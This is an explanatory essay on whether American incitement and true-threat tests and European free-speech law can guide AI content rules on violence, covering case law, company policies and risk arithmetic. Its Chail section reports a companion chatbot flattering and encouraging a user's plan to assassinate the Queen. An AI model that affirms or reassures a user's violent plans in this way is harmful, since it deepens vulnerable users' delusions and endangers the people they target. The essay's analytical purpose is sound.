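# Using Incitement and True-Threat Law to Set AI Content Rules on Violence

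## Why legal tests for violent speech interest AI companies

Most legal systems let the state punish some speech about violence. A person can go to prison for urging a crowd to burn down a building or sending a neighbour a death threat, but usually not for writing a novel about a massacre or arguing in print that a revolution would be justified. Courts tell these cases apart with legal tests, which are sets of conditions that must be met before the state can punish speech. American judges have worked on theirs for about a century, and European and international bodies have built their own.

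Companies that run AI chatbots face a similar problem. Their users ask for battle scenes, campaign speeches, threatening letters, manifestos and histories of terrorism, and each company has to decide in advance which of these its model should write. It records these decisions in a content policy, its written rules on what its models may produce and what users may do with them. Although judges designed the courts' tests for a different purpose, they are an obvious place to look for such rules because they are public and come with decades of decided cases.

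### Two ways of protecting speech

The First Amendment forbids the US government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court reads it to protect almost any speech outside a few narrow categories. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024), a short guide for members of Congress, lists eight: incitement, true threats, fighting words, speech integral to criminal conduct, defamation, fraud, obscenity and child pornography.

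Incitement and true threats matter most for violence. Incitement means urging others to commit unlawful acts, and since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969 the law may punish it only if the speaker directs the words at imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. A true threat is a serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. Prosecutors must also show that the speaker knew the words would come across as threatening violence, or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that they would. Speech integral to criminal conduct is a looser category that includes soliciting a crime or conspiring to commit one.

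If a law restricts protected speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is the least restrictive means of advancing a compelling interest. It rarely succeeds. The government has much more room to restrict speech in an unprotected category, though not complete freedom. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a local law against fighting words, which are insults likely to provoke a fight on the spot, because the law covered only insults about race, religion and a few other subjects. The Court has also been unwilling to add new categories, and declined to add violent entertainment. It has not upheld any government action on the basis of fighting words since it recognised that category in 1942. American governments therefore cannot ban most violent material, whether a gory film or an essay defending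 political assassination in the abstract.

The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, gives everyone a right to freedom of expression in Article 10 and then lets states restrict that right for listed purposes, including public safety and the prevention of crime. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law divides the analysis into three questions: whether the restriction had a basis in law, whether it pursued one of the listed aims, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". The third question decides most cases. A restriction is "necessary" only if it meets a pressing social need, a standard stricter than "useful" or "reasonable" but less strict than "indispensable". The restriction must also be proportionate to its aim, with no milder measure that would have achieved it. The right covers even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Article 19 of the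 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, follows much the same pattern.

An American court mostly asks what kind of speech is before it, while the European Court of Human Rights asks whether this restriction, on this speaker, with this penalty, was justified. The American categories are somewhat harder to turn into written rules for a machine than they look, because deciding whether words amount to incitement can take nearly as many facts about the setting as the European assessment does. Their apparent simplicity will probably still make them more tempting to a company looking for a rule.

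### The First Amendment binds governments

None of this obliges OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, to write anything for anyone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019), quoted in Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’*, that the free speech clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". A company would break no constitutional rule by training its model to refuse to write murder scenes, even if the policy were unwise, whereas a legislature that banned such scenes in fiction would almost certainly lose in court.

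An AI company may even have a constitutional right to set its own content rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated selecting and shaping other people's expression as a form of speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's refusals count as editorial choices of that kind. The Court also confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing someone else's speech. The European Convention likewise addresses "interference by public authority", but the Strasbourg court has held that states must sometimes take active steps to protect expression, so the division between public and private is a little less sharp there.

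A company that adopts a legal test does so by choice, and it can combine sources as it likes. Anthropic had no duty to follow the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights or Apple's terms of service, but Fortune (2026) reports that its 2023 constitution, a list of principles for Claude, drew on both.

Apart from convenience, companies have two legal reasons to care about the tests. The first concerns what governments can demand of them. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, starts from the premise that speech that is unprotected when a person produces it is also unprotected when AI produces it. Daniel Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, applies the same reasoning to chatbot output. The First Amendment does not protect output that amounts to incitement or a true threat, but a law that targets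 a chatbot's message outside the narrow exceptions faces strict scrutiny and will probably fail. If Lyons is right, these exceptions mark roughly how far an American legislature could go in dictating what a model refuses, and any stricter rules would have to come from the company.

The other reason is the threat of lawsuits. When people sue over harm that followed a conversation with a chatbot, the company can argue that the output was protected speech. A commentator for AEI, a Washington think tank, expects that if courts accept this defense, most injury claims will fail unless the plaintiffs can satisfy the incitement test. Courts have not settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her fourteen-year-old son's suicide, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She left the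 question open for a later stage, but the parties settled in January 2026 and no appeals court reviewed her decision. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Christian Dobson Santiago (2026) argues that the court focused on the wrong party, because people who read a chatbot's answers have a right to receive information whether or not the machine counts as a speaker. Sunstein also relies on the rights of readers, and decades of precedent about human audiences support the argument. If it prevails, the incitement test, which was written in 1969 for a speaker addressing a crowd, could decide whether families can recover damages from AI companies.

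### Three decisions in one policy

An AI content policy settles at least three questions, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) covers all of them in one short text.

AI companies make three decisions about violent speech. The first is what the model writes. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer factual, historical and educational questions without the operational detail. The second is what happens to the user's account. If OpenAI finds that someone has broken its rules badly enough, it revokes their access, closes their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. The third is whether to report the user to the police, which is called a referral. OpenAI does this when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

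Refusing a request, banning a user and referring someone to the police are separate decisions. By OpenAI's account, most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. Mistakes also do very different amounts of harm. A novelist who is wrongly refused can rephrase the request or write the scene unaided. A wrongful ban takes away a tool that the person may depend on for work. A wrongful referral can bring police to someone's door, which an appeal to the company cannot undo. A company would presumably want more evidence at each step, and a legal condition that suits one decision may be useless for another. For example, OpenAI's standard for calling the police includes imminence, but its standard for refusing does not mention timing. That seems sensible, because helping with a plan for an attack next year is no better than helping with one for tonight.

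Companies also need ways to apply their written rules. Training is the main way to shape what the model writes. In Anthropic's method, Fortune explains, the model uses the principles in its constitution to critique and revise its own answers during training, so the company relies less on human feedback. Companies also use automated checks. OpenAI uses classifiers, which are programs that label text (as a threat or as harmless, for example), along with blocklists and tools that match files against known material. When these flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context because, OpenAI says, automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Intent is a large part of what American courts examine in incitement and threat cases, so the automated checks, the cheapest and fastest part of the system, are weak at a judgment that a test borrowed from those cases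 would rely on heavily.

A company that borrows a legal test does not have to make its rules as public or predictable as law. The European Court of Human Rights treats a rule as "law" only if people can find it and can foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of their actions. Anthropic writes that it may publish some of its specific guidelines for Claude, while others may serve mainly in training "without broad publication". There may be good reasons for this, since a published list of tricks to watch for helps the people who use them, but it also leaves users unable to adjust to the unpublished rules.

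### What a court knows and what a model knows

Sunstein gives the cry "Destroy this building!" as an example of words that the state may punish if the circumstances make immediate lawbreaking likely. A court trying that case knows who shouted, to whom, where, and what happened next. It can find out whether the listeners were a crowd outside with hammers or an audience in a theatre. Witnesses testify, lawyers for both sides argue over what the speaker meant, and a higher court can correct the result.

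Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a speech ending in that line. The user could be a playwright, a history teacher or someone with a crowd waiting, and the words might be identical in all three cases. The model often has only the conversation to go on. It cannot confirm who the user is, and anyone could type a stated purpose such as "it's for a play". The speech has no audience yet and may never have one. Sunstein similarly argues that if a chatbot writes a libel at a user's request and the user never passes it on, no one has been libelled. The facts that would make a piece of writing unlawful often arise after the model has finished, where it has no access to them.

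An AI company can know more than its model does in a single chat. Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and it passes some of what it learns to Claude through its guidelines. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can draw on those notes for a limited time in later chats, so a request that looks ordinary by itself may look different beside a threat from the day before. In OpenAI's internal tests of cases where the danger was to other people, safe responses improved by 52% when the case was spread over several conversations and by 16% within one long conversation. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is hard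 to tell how many cases the system still misses. The summaries also carry forward only what the user typed, so they cannot show whether a crowd the user mentions exists.

An AI model has more options than a judge, who must decide whether the state may punish a finished speech. The model can ask the user what the speech is for, or write most of it and leave out the dangerous part. Leaving out that part is close to what OpenAI means by "safe completion", which is refusing the unsafe parts of a request and helping cautiously with the rest.

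### From punishing speech to producing it

American judges deliberately set tests for violent speech that err in the speaker's favour, because a mistaken conviction can put someone in prison for speaking and the fear of one keeps other people quiet. A chatbot's refusal does far less damage to the person refused. This is a good argument for letting models turn down requests that fall well short of incitement. A model that refused only incitement would write abstract calls for murder on demand.

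The argument has limits, because a model's rule applies to everyone who makes a similar request, whereas a verdict decides only one defendant's case. The model also refuses before anyone has established that the words would do harm. American courts distrust prior restraints, which are official orders that stop speech in advance, for much the same reason. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, the Supreme Court said their special vice is that they suppress communication before "an adequate determination that it is unprotected". A private company's refusal is not legally a prior restraint, and the user can still write the speech without help, but that freedom will become somewhat less useful as more people write with these systems.

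A company also cannot simply tell its model to follow free speech law. Sunstein imagines a one-sentence statute that forbids generative AI from producing any speech the First Amendment does not protect. He suspects that it might be unconstitutionally vague, because the doctrine is too complex to support criminal liability. The same sentence in a content policy would face no constitutional challenge, but it would give a model very little guidance. Whether tests that judges built to limit punishment can serve as rules for generation may well vary by condition. Imminence, likelihood, specificity and intent each depend on different facts, and some of those facts are much easier to establish from a chat than others.

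## The American incitement test: imminence and likelihood

The US Supreme Court adopted its present rule for incitement in 1969, after fifty years in which it upheld convictions for anti-war leaflets, newspaper articles and organising a political party. Two of the rule's conditions, imminence and likelihood, are the hardest to apply to a chatbot because both depend on what happens after it writes the text. A user can wait weeks before delivering a speech the chatbot wrote, and a risk too small to matter in one answer can add up across millions of answers.

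### From Schenck to Dennis

In 1917 Charles Schenck, general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia, and his fellow defendants printed 15,000 leaflets against the wartime draft and sent some to drafted men. In the leaflets, they compared a conscript to a convict, told readers to "Assert Your Rights" and recommended, at least on the surface, only peaceful measures such as petitioning for repeal. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld their convictions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned in the opinion, edited in Teaching American History's *Schenck v. United States*, that nobody would send such a leaflet without hoping for some effect, and that the only effect the sender could expect on drafted men was to make them obstruct the draft.

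Holmes asked whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress had a right to prevent, and called this "a question of proximity and degree". He conceded that the leaflet would have been lawful in peacetime. His famous example was a man falsely shouting fire in a theatre, where panic follows within seconds. The danger from a leaflet about the Thirteenth Amendment is much less immediate. The Court applied the phrase much more loosely than its wording suggests, and soon upheld convictions for twelve newspaper articles and for a single speech by the socialist leader Eugene Debs.

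Holmes changed his position within the year. Dissenting in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), he wrote that only "the present danger of immediate evil", or an intent to bring it about, could justify limits on opinion. The Court did not adopt his view, and in *Whitney v. California* (1927) it held that advocating violent means of political change was dangerous enough for a state to ban outright.

The "clear and present danger" test was especially hard to apply in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951). A jury had convicted leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The nine-month trial produced a 16,000-page record. The defendants had set no date for a revolution, and the judge told the jury to convict only if the defendants intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit".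 According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Dennis v. United States*, the government had presented no evidence that their activities created a present danger of revolution.

Learned Hand, the appeals judge who heard the case first, therefore restated the test. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that he considered how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait before acting. He answered that courts should ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. If G is the gravity, P is the probability and B is the burden on speech, the government may act when G × P is greater than B. Hand supplied no numbers, and timing matters in the formula only if it affects P.

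Four justices adopted Hand's formula, two more upheld the convictions for their own reasons, and Hugo Black and William Douglas dissented. Fornieri's *Dennis v. United States* places the result between "clear and present danger" and the older "bad tendency" test, under which the state could punish words merely for tending towards harm.

### What the Court decided in Brandenburg

On 28 June 1964 a Cincinnati television reporter and cameraman filmed a Ku Klux Klan rally on an Ohio farm at the invitation of Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader. The film shows twelve hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross. Only the participants and the news crew were there. Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". He added that the Klan would march on Congress on the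 Fourth of July. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. It held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy "is directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also likely to incite or produce it. Because every condition must be met, the First Amendment still protects a speaker who intends a riot tomorrow but has no chance of starting one. It also protects a speaker whose careless words are very likely to start a riot that he does not want.

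Brandenburg won because the Ohio statute punished people who merely taught that violence was proper, and neither the indictment nor the jury instructions narrowed it to incitement. The Court never went through his speech condition by condition, but others have. Teaching American History's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* points to the conditional wording, since saying that revenge "might have to be" taken is not a call to take it now. *In Defense of Brandenburg* (Sykes, 2019) recounts that his lawyer, Allen Brown, told the justices that the speech was "hyperbole self-evidently stupid and silly" and that Brandenburg had never specified the revenge. The only event with a date was the march, six days away, and marching is lawful.

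The Court did not formally overrule *Dennis*. It explained in a footnote that it had upheld the Smith Act, the law used against the Communist leaders, on the theory that the Act already distinguished advocacy from incitement. That account is generous, because nobody in *Dennis* proved that a revolution was close. Black and Douglas agreed with the result in *Brandenburg* but wrote separately to say that "clear and present danger" should have no place in First Amendment law.

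### Directed to incitement

Gregory Hess won his case mainly because two witnesses said he did not seem to be talking to anyone in particular. In May 1970, between 100 and 150 anti-war demonstrators at Indiana University blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies walked up the street to clear them. As the sheriff passed, Hess, who was standing off the street, said either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again". The witnesses testified that he was facing the crowd but did not appear to be urging it back into the road, and that he was no louder than the people around him.

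In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court majority concluded that Hess was not advocating any action "in the normal sense" because he had not directed his statement to any person or group. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, found this a strange reading of a man speaking loudly to a crowd. He argued that the trial court had been free to disbelieve the witnesses and that the sentence could easily pass for an exhortation. He had a point about the evidence, and his objection shows how much the result depended on Hess's position, volume and audience, which can't be learned from his six words alone.

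The condition also separates praise for past violence from a call for more of it, since someone who cheers a killing may be repellent without trying to bring about another one immediately. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi suggested that the government might prosecute people who celebrated his death for incitement. *In defense of fiery words*, published by the American free speech organisation FIRE, relied on *Brandenburg* and *Hess* to argue against this return to the law of 1927.

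With a chatbot, the "directed to" condition raises the problem of whether a machine can intend anything. That problem matters less for the other two conditions, imminence and likelihood, because an outsider could in principle measure both without knowing what anyone was thinking.

### Imminent lawless action

The rest of the reasoning in *Hess* depended largely on the word "later". The majority wrote that the statement was at best "counsel for present moderation" and at worst advocacy of illegal action "at some indefinite future time", neither of which was enough for incitement. Rehnquist replied that "later" could also mean more or less immediate action against police who were still in the street. The justices did not specify, in *Hess* or *Brandenburg*, how many minutes or days away illegal action can be before its timing counts as indefinite.

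American judges insist on imminence mainly because time allows other people to answer. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in his separate opinion in *Whitney* that where there is time to expose a bad argument through discussion, the remedy is more speech. Even the *Dennis* opinion starts from the idea that "speech can rebut speech". If a speaker calls for a riot next month, opponents have time to argue, friends to talk the listeners out of it and the police to prepare, but none of them has that time if the call is for a riot in the next five minutes.

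This reason assumes that other people hear or read the words, which is usually true of a speech to a crowd or a newspaper article but much less often true of a private conversation.

### Likely to produce it

The case of Charles Evers, a Mississippi leader of the civil rights organisation NAACP, was decided on likelihood. In 1966 several hundred Black residents of Claiborne County voted to boycott white merchants until the authorities and businesses met their demands, which included desegregated schools and the hiring of Black police officers. In April 1969, after police shot and killed a young Black man, Evers told a crowd of several hundred "we're gonna break your damn neck" if any of them went into the "racist stores". The merchants sued, and a state judge ordered the organisers to pay $1,250,699.

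In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that listeners might have understood Evers as inviting violence, or at least as trying to frighten people. It then looked at what happened after his speeches. The trial judge had identified ten incidents during the boycott, including shots fired into houses and a brick through a windscreen. The incidents with known dates all took place in 1966. With one possible exception, the 1966 violence came weeks or months after Evers's April 1966 speech. The judge found no violence after the 1969 speeches. The Court said that if violence had followed the strong language, there would have been "a substantial question" whether Evers was liable.

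*Claiborne* was a suit for damages, which makes it a closer precedent than *Brandenburg* for families who sue an AI company. The Court said that a speaker whose words were likely to incite lawless action could be liable for unlawful conduct that followed "within a reasonable period". That phrase sounds somewhat looser than "imminent", but the Court also applied *Brandenburg* by name and gave no sign that it meant to relax the test.

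The justices ruled thirteen years after the 1969 speeches, with testimony from 144 witnesses on file, and judged likelihood partly by the outcome. They could also read Evers's threat alongside the rest of his rhetoric. Two days before it, in a speech the police recorded, he had told white residents that his side would "shoot you with our ballots and with our bucks", and that it would be wrong to shoot or bomb anyone. A program that scored each sentence separately would probably flag the ballots line along with the threat.

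### A text that waits

To apply imminence to generated text, a company first has to decide when to start counting the time until the violence. Suppose that on 1 March a user asks a model for a speech urging a crowd to burn down a warehouse "tonight", and delivers it on 20 March. The speech looks fairly safe if the company counts from when it was written, because the violence is nineteen days away, but the violence is only hours away if the company counts from delivery. The wording is the same either way, and the model generated it without any information about when it would be delivered.

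If a model measured imminence from the moment of writing, it could produce almost any call to violence, because the user still has to print, post or read out the text before anyone can act on it. If it measured from delivery, it would need the time of an event that has not happened yet. The model can see any timing stated in the text, such as "tonight" or "when the whistle blows", and *Hess* shows that judges take such words seriously. But a rule based on them would be very easy to avoid, because the user could ask for the speech with the time left blank.

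Recorded speech raised this problem long before chatbots. Sykes, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Brandenburg, says Ohio argued that the speech created a clear and present danger because it was broadcast to a wide audience. The Supreme Court mentioned the broadcasts but did not discuss whether they made a legal difference. Sykes asks what imminence and likelihood mean for a tweet, which a stranger may read at any time, but concludes that *Brandenburg*'s principles should stay.

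A company could ask whether a text, if someone delivered it as written to the audience it addresses, would urge them to commit violence there and then. A model can answer this from the text alone. But the test can't be the whole rule, because it would also flag a playwright's scene in which a character addresses a mob. It would also miss a call for violence next year, which a company has little reason to have its model write either. When deciding what a model should produce, a company should probably treat imminence as making a request worse, but it should not accept a request just because the violence isn't imminent.

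### Encouragement over three weeks: the Chail case

Jaswant Singh Chail's case involved thousands of short messages, rather than a single text like the warehouse speech. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Chail, aged nineteen, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off. He said he was there to kill the Queen. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, set out the events that led to this, with dates for many of Chail's exchanges with a chatbot.

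Chail formed his plan well before he began using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed Indian civilians. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family. In September he looked up information about Christmas at Sandringham, a royal residence, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app on which users create artificial companions, and named his companion Sarai. By Christmas, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, they had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them intimate.

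On 5 December Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin. It replied "I'm impressed", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and when he asked whether it still loved him, it answered "Absolutely I do". On 11 December he wrote that he would probably die achieving his purpose. The chatbot answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it did not.

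On 17 December Chail told the chatbot he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. According to the BBC, it replied, "That's very wise", and when he asked why, it said, "I know that you are very well trained." He also asked whether he would be able to do it, and it answered "Yes" and "You will", according to an essay by James Vincent excerpted in the Humanist Discussion Group's *what chatbots chat you into*. The next day Chail suggested that the chatbot loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". A day later it told him the love was real.

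On 21 December he filmed himself in the mask, announcing the assassination. On 22 December he asked the chatbot whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day. On 24 December he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

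Chail climbed into the grounds the next morning and surrendered when the officer challenged him. He later told detectives that while hiding he remembered the message saying his purpose was to live, and decided he was not a killer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. He received nine years in custody and five more on licence, and was first treated in a secure hospital. Three psychiatrists disagreed about his condition. One thought his loneliness and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The prosecution's expert doubted that he was psychotic, but thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have bolstered his intentions. The judge found that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas and believed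 he was communicating with an angel through the app. He also found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill.

No court had to decide whether the replies were incitement, and American law did not apply, but the dates show that the test would fit badly. The chatbot's clearest endorsement, "That's very wise", came eight days before the attempt, and its reassurance about going early came three days before. By the last night, when violence was plainly imminent, it was partly objecting. A judge who considered each message separately might find the worst ones too early and the last one too mixed to be incitement, even though the messages together gave a man with a crossbow affection and approval for about three weeks.

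The usual reason for requiring imminence is also weaker here. Delay is supposed to give other people time to answer, but Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, and other people could not rebut messages they never saw. The BBC quotes Valentina Pitardi, a researcher at the University of Surrey, as saying that AI friends always agree with their users, which "always reinforces what you're thinking". The delay did eventually help, however, because it gave Chail two weeks to remember the one message, from the chatbot itself, that contradicted his plan.

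American incitement law largely does not cover slow encouragement of violence, even when it comes from a person rather than a chatbot. In *Words We Fear*, VanLandingham (2019) distinguishes speech that directs or plots an attack, which the state may punish, from propaganda that radicalises and recruits, most of which the Constitution protects. She objects strongly to members of Congress who press social media companies to remove the protected kind. A company deciding what its own chatbot should say to a lonely user is in a different position, because it would be restraining its own product and could look at the whole conversation. For that company, whether the messages are moving toward violence seems a more useful test than the timing of any single message.

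### One output and a hundred million

Likelihood can mean the chance that violence will occur or the amount by which the words raise that chance. By 17 December, the chance that Chail would attempt something violent was high whatever the chatbot answered, and how much its answers raised that chance is unknown. *Brandenburg* requires that the words be likely to "incite or produce" the action, which suggests that likelihood means the added risk. For nearly all outputs, that added risk must be tiny.

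It can still matter in bulk. Take some invented figures. A chatbot produces 100 million outputs about violence, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading someone to commit a violent act that would not otherwise have happened. No single output is remotely likely to cause violence. The expected number of acts is the number of outputs multiplied by the chance for each:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10

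The chance of at least one act comes from working out the chance of none. One output leads to nothing with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, all n of them lead to nothing with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one act is:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − (0.9999999)^100,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

A company that applied the likelihood condition to each output would therefore allow all 100 million and should expect about ten acts of violence.

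The result depends heavily on p, the chance per output, which nobody knows. If p were ten times smaller, the company should expect one act, and the chance of at least one would fall to about 63%. If p were a hundred times smaller, that chance would be about 10%. Independence is also doubtful, because every copy of a model shares the same faults, so bad outputs may come in clusters. Clustering would leave the expected number of acts at ten but make it more likely that there are none or very many.

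Courts rarely have to consider the combined risk of many people's speech, because they try one speaker at a time and each speaker has a separate claim to be heard. Evers did not have to answer for every angry speech in Mississippi. A company writes one rule for all its outputs, so it would be odd to ignore their combined effect.

### What persuasion experiments add

Researchers cannot measure p directly, since no ethical experiment would encourage randomly chosen people to commit violence, but they have measured how far chatbots change political opinions. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received basic personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with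 those details was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger project, suggests that training and instructions affect a model's persuasiveness more than tailoring the argument to the person or using a bigger model. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

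AI persuasion had larger effects in some real elections than in others. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points.

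These are substantial effects for a short conversation, and all three teams used models that are now old. But the results provide very little evidence about violence. The participants were volunteers answering survey questions about ordinary politics, and shifting a few points on a scale is very different from buying a weapon. Average effects also don't show how chatbots affect the rare people who might act, and the likelihood of violence depends almost entirely on those people. The election experiments tested in particular whether a chatbot could persuade people who disagreed with it. Chail already had a plan, and the worry is that the chatbot made it seem wiser to him.

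Evidence from actual attacks is no more precise. VanLandingham cites a review for the US National Institute of Justice, which found that the internet played at least some role in just under half of the radicalisation cases examined. "Some role" could mean anything from a decisive influence to a few videos watched after the person had made up their mind.

### Counting scale with the Dennis formula

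Hand's formula can include numbers that the likelihood condition leaves out. If G is the harm of one violent act, then on the invented figures above, a company that allows all 100 million outputs accepts an expected harm of 10 × G. The formula has no minimum probability, so even a small P matters if the harm is grave enough.

Scale alone does not justify refusing, however, because the number of harmless outputs refused grows along with the number of acts prevented. Refusing all 100 million outputs would prevent at most ten acts, or one for every 10 million refusals, and nearly all the refused outputs would be harmless histories, thrillers and arguments. The ratio is the same whether the company handles a thousand requests or a billion. The company can improve it by finding the requests where the risk is concentrated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one output in a thousand carries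 half the total risk. Refusing those 100,000 outputs would prevent up to five acts, or one for every 20,000 refusals. Even these outputs would each fall far short of the likelihood condition, since at least 19,999 in 20,000 would not have led to an act.

This is an attractive way to write a content policy, but the formula required someone to estimate the danger of a radical movement, and the people who did so were usually frightened of it. In *Dennis* the evil was the violent overthrow of the government. If G is that large, almost any P is enough to justify punishment, and the judges upheld prison sentences for people who had taught Marxism and were waiting for a suitable moment. In his separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, Douglas wrote that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny", and that judges attached to the status quo had made them seem serious. He thought *Dennis*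 had distorted the older test "beyond recognition".

After *Brandenburg*, officials could no longer act on that estimate unless violence was imminent. The change first benefited a Klansman, but it also helped people very unlike him. Eleanor Holmes Norton, a Black civil rights lawyer whose name was on the ACLU's brief for the Klansman, told Sykes that she relished such cases because "the left and civil rights activists were the primary users of free speech". Thirteen years after *Brandenburg*, the Supreme Court relied on it to protect Evers.

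A company that used Hand's formula could not imprison anyone, so its mistakes would do much less harm than those in *Dennis*, but it could still repeat the bias. Employees asked to imagine the worst result of an essay defending revolution will imagine something terrible and have no data for estimating its probability. The formula is safer when the company can observe some of the risk, as when a user describes a weapon, a target and a date, than when the only evidence of danger is that the opinion is extreme.

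## The American true-threat test

American courts can punish a threat of violence without proof that the violence was imminent or likely. If a man writes to his neighbour "I will kill you next summer", prosecutors can charge him even if he has no weapon or plan, although the date is far too distant for incitement. A court can find most of what it needs in the message and the history between the two people, so this test looks easier to apply to a chatbot's output than the incitement test. But a threat requires someone who makes it, someone who receives it and a guilty state of mind, and one of these is often missing when a machine writes the words.

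### Fear as the harm

The leading case is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The justices disagreed about much else, but they agreed that threats are harmful because the target fears violence, the fear disrupts the target's life, and the violence may happen. Only the last of these harms depends on how likely the violence is. The fear begins as soon as the target reads the message, even if the sender is bluffing.

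Norton (2025) adds that threats silence people. Targets stop going out, using the phone, posting online or making music, so a court that protects a threat in the name of free speech may reduce speech overall.

There is also less reason to require imminence for threats. Judges require it for incitement because delay gives other people time to reply, but nobody can refute a threat. Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out in her *Counterman* dissent that even public figures cannot protect themselves from serious threats by answering in public. Delay does give the police more time to act, but the target also spends longer in fear.

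Likelihood still matters in a weaker form, because a court considers how likely the words make violence seem, whatever the actual odds. The word "true" excludes jokes and exaggerations that, in context, do not convey a real possibility of violence, such as "I am going to kill you for showing up late". Charles Evers's warning about broken necks might have been a harder case if prosecutors had charged it as a threat, because the Supreme Court relied on the lack of violence after his 1969 speeches, which is weak evidence about whether shoppers in the crowd were afraid.

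### Watts, Black and Elonis

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young opponent of the Vietnam War told a small crowd that if the army ever armed him, President Lyndon Johnson was the first person he would want to "get in my sights". In an unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court called this political hyperbole and reversed his conviction. *Assessing Online True Threats and Their Impacts* (Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag, 2023) lists the facts that helped him: he spoke during a political debate, he vowed that the army would never induct him, and both he and the crowd laughed, which a transcript of the sentence would not show.

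*Virginia v. Black* (2003) concerned two cross burnings, one by the Ku Klux Klan at a rally and one by two men in their Black neighbour's yard. Five justices accepted Virginia's ban on cross burning with intent to intimidate. The usual definition of a true threat comes from this case, and in its original wording the speaker "means to communicate" an intent to commit violence. The speaker does not have to intend to carry out the threat.

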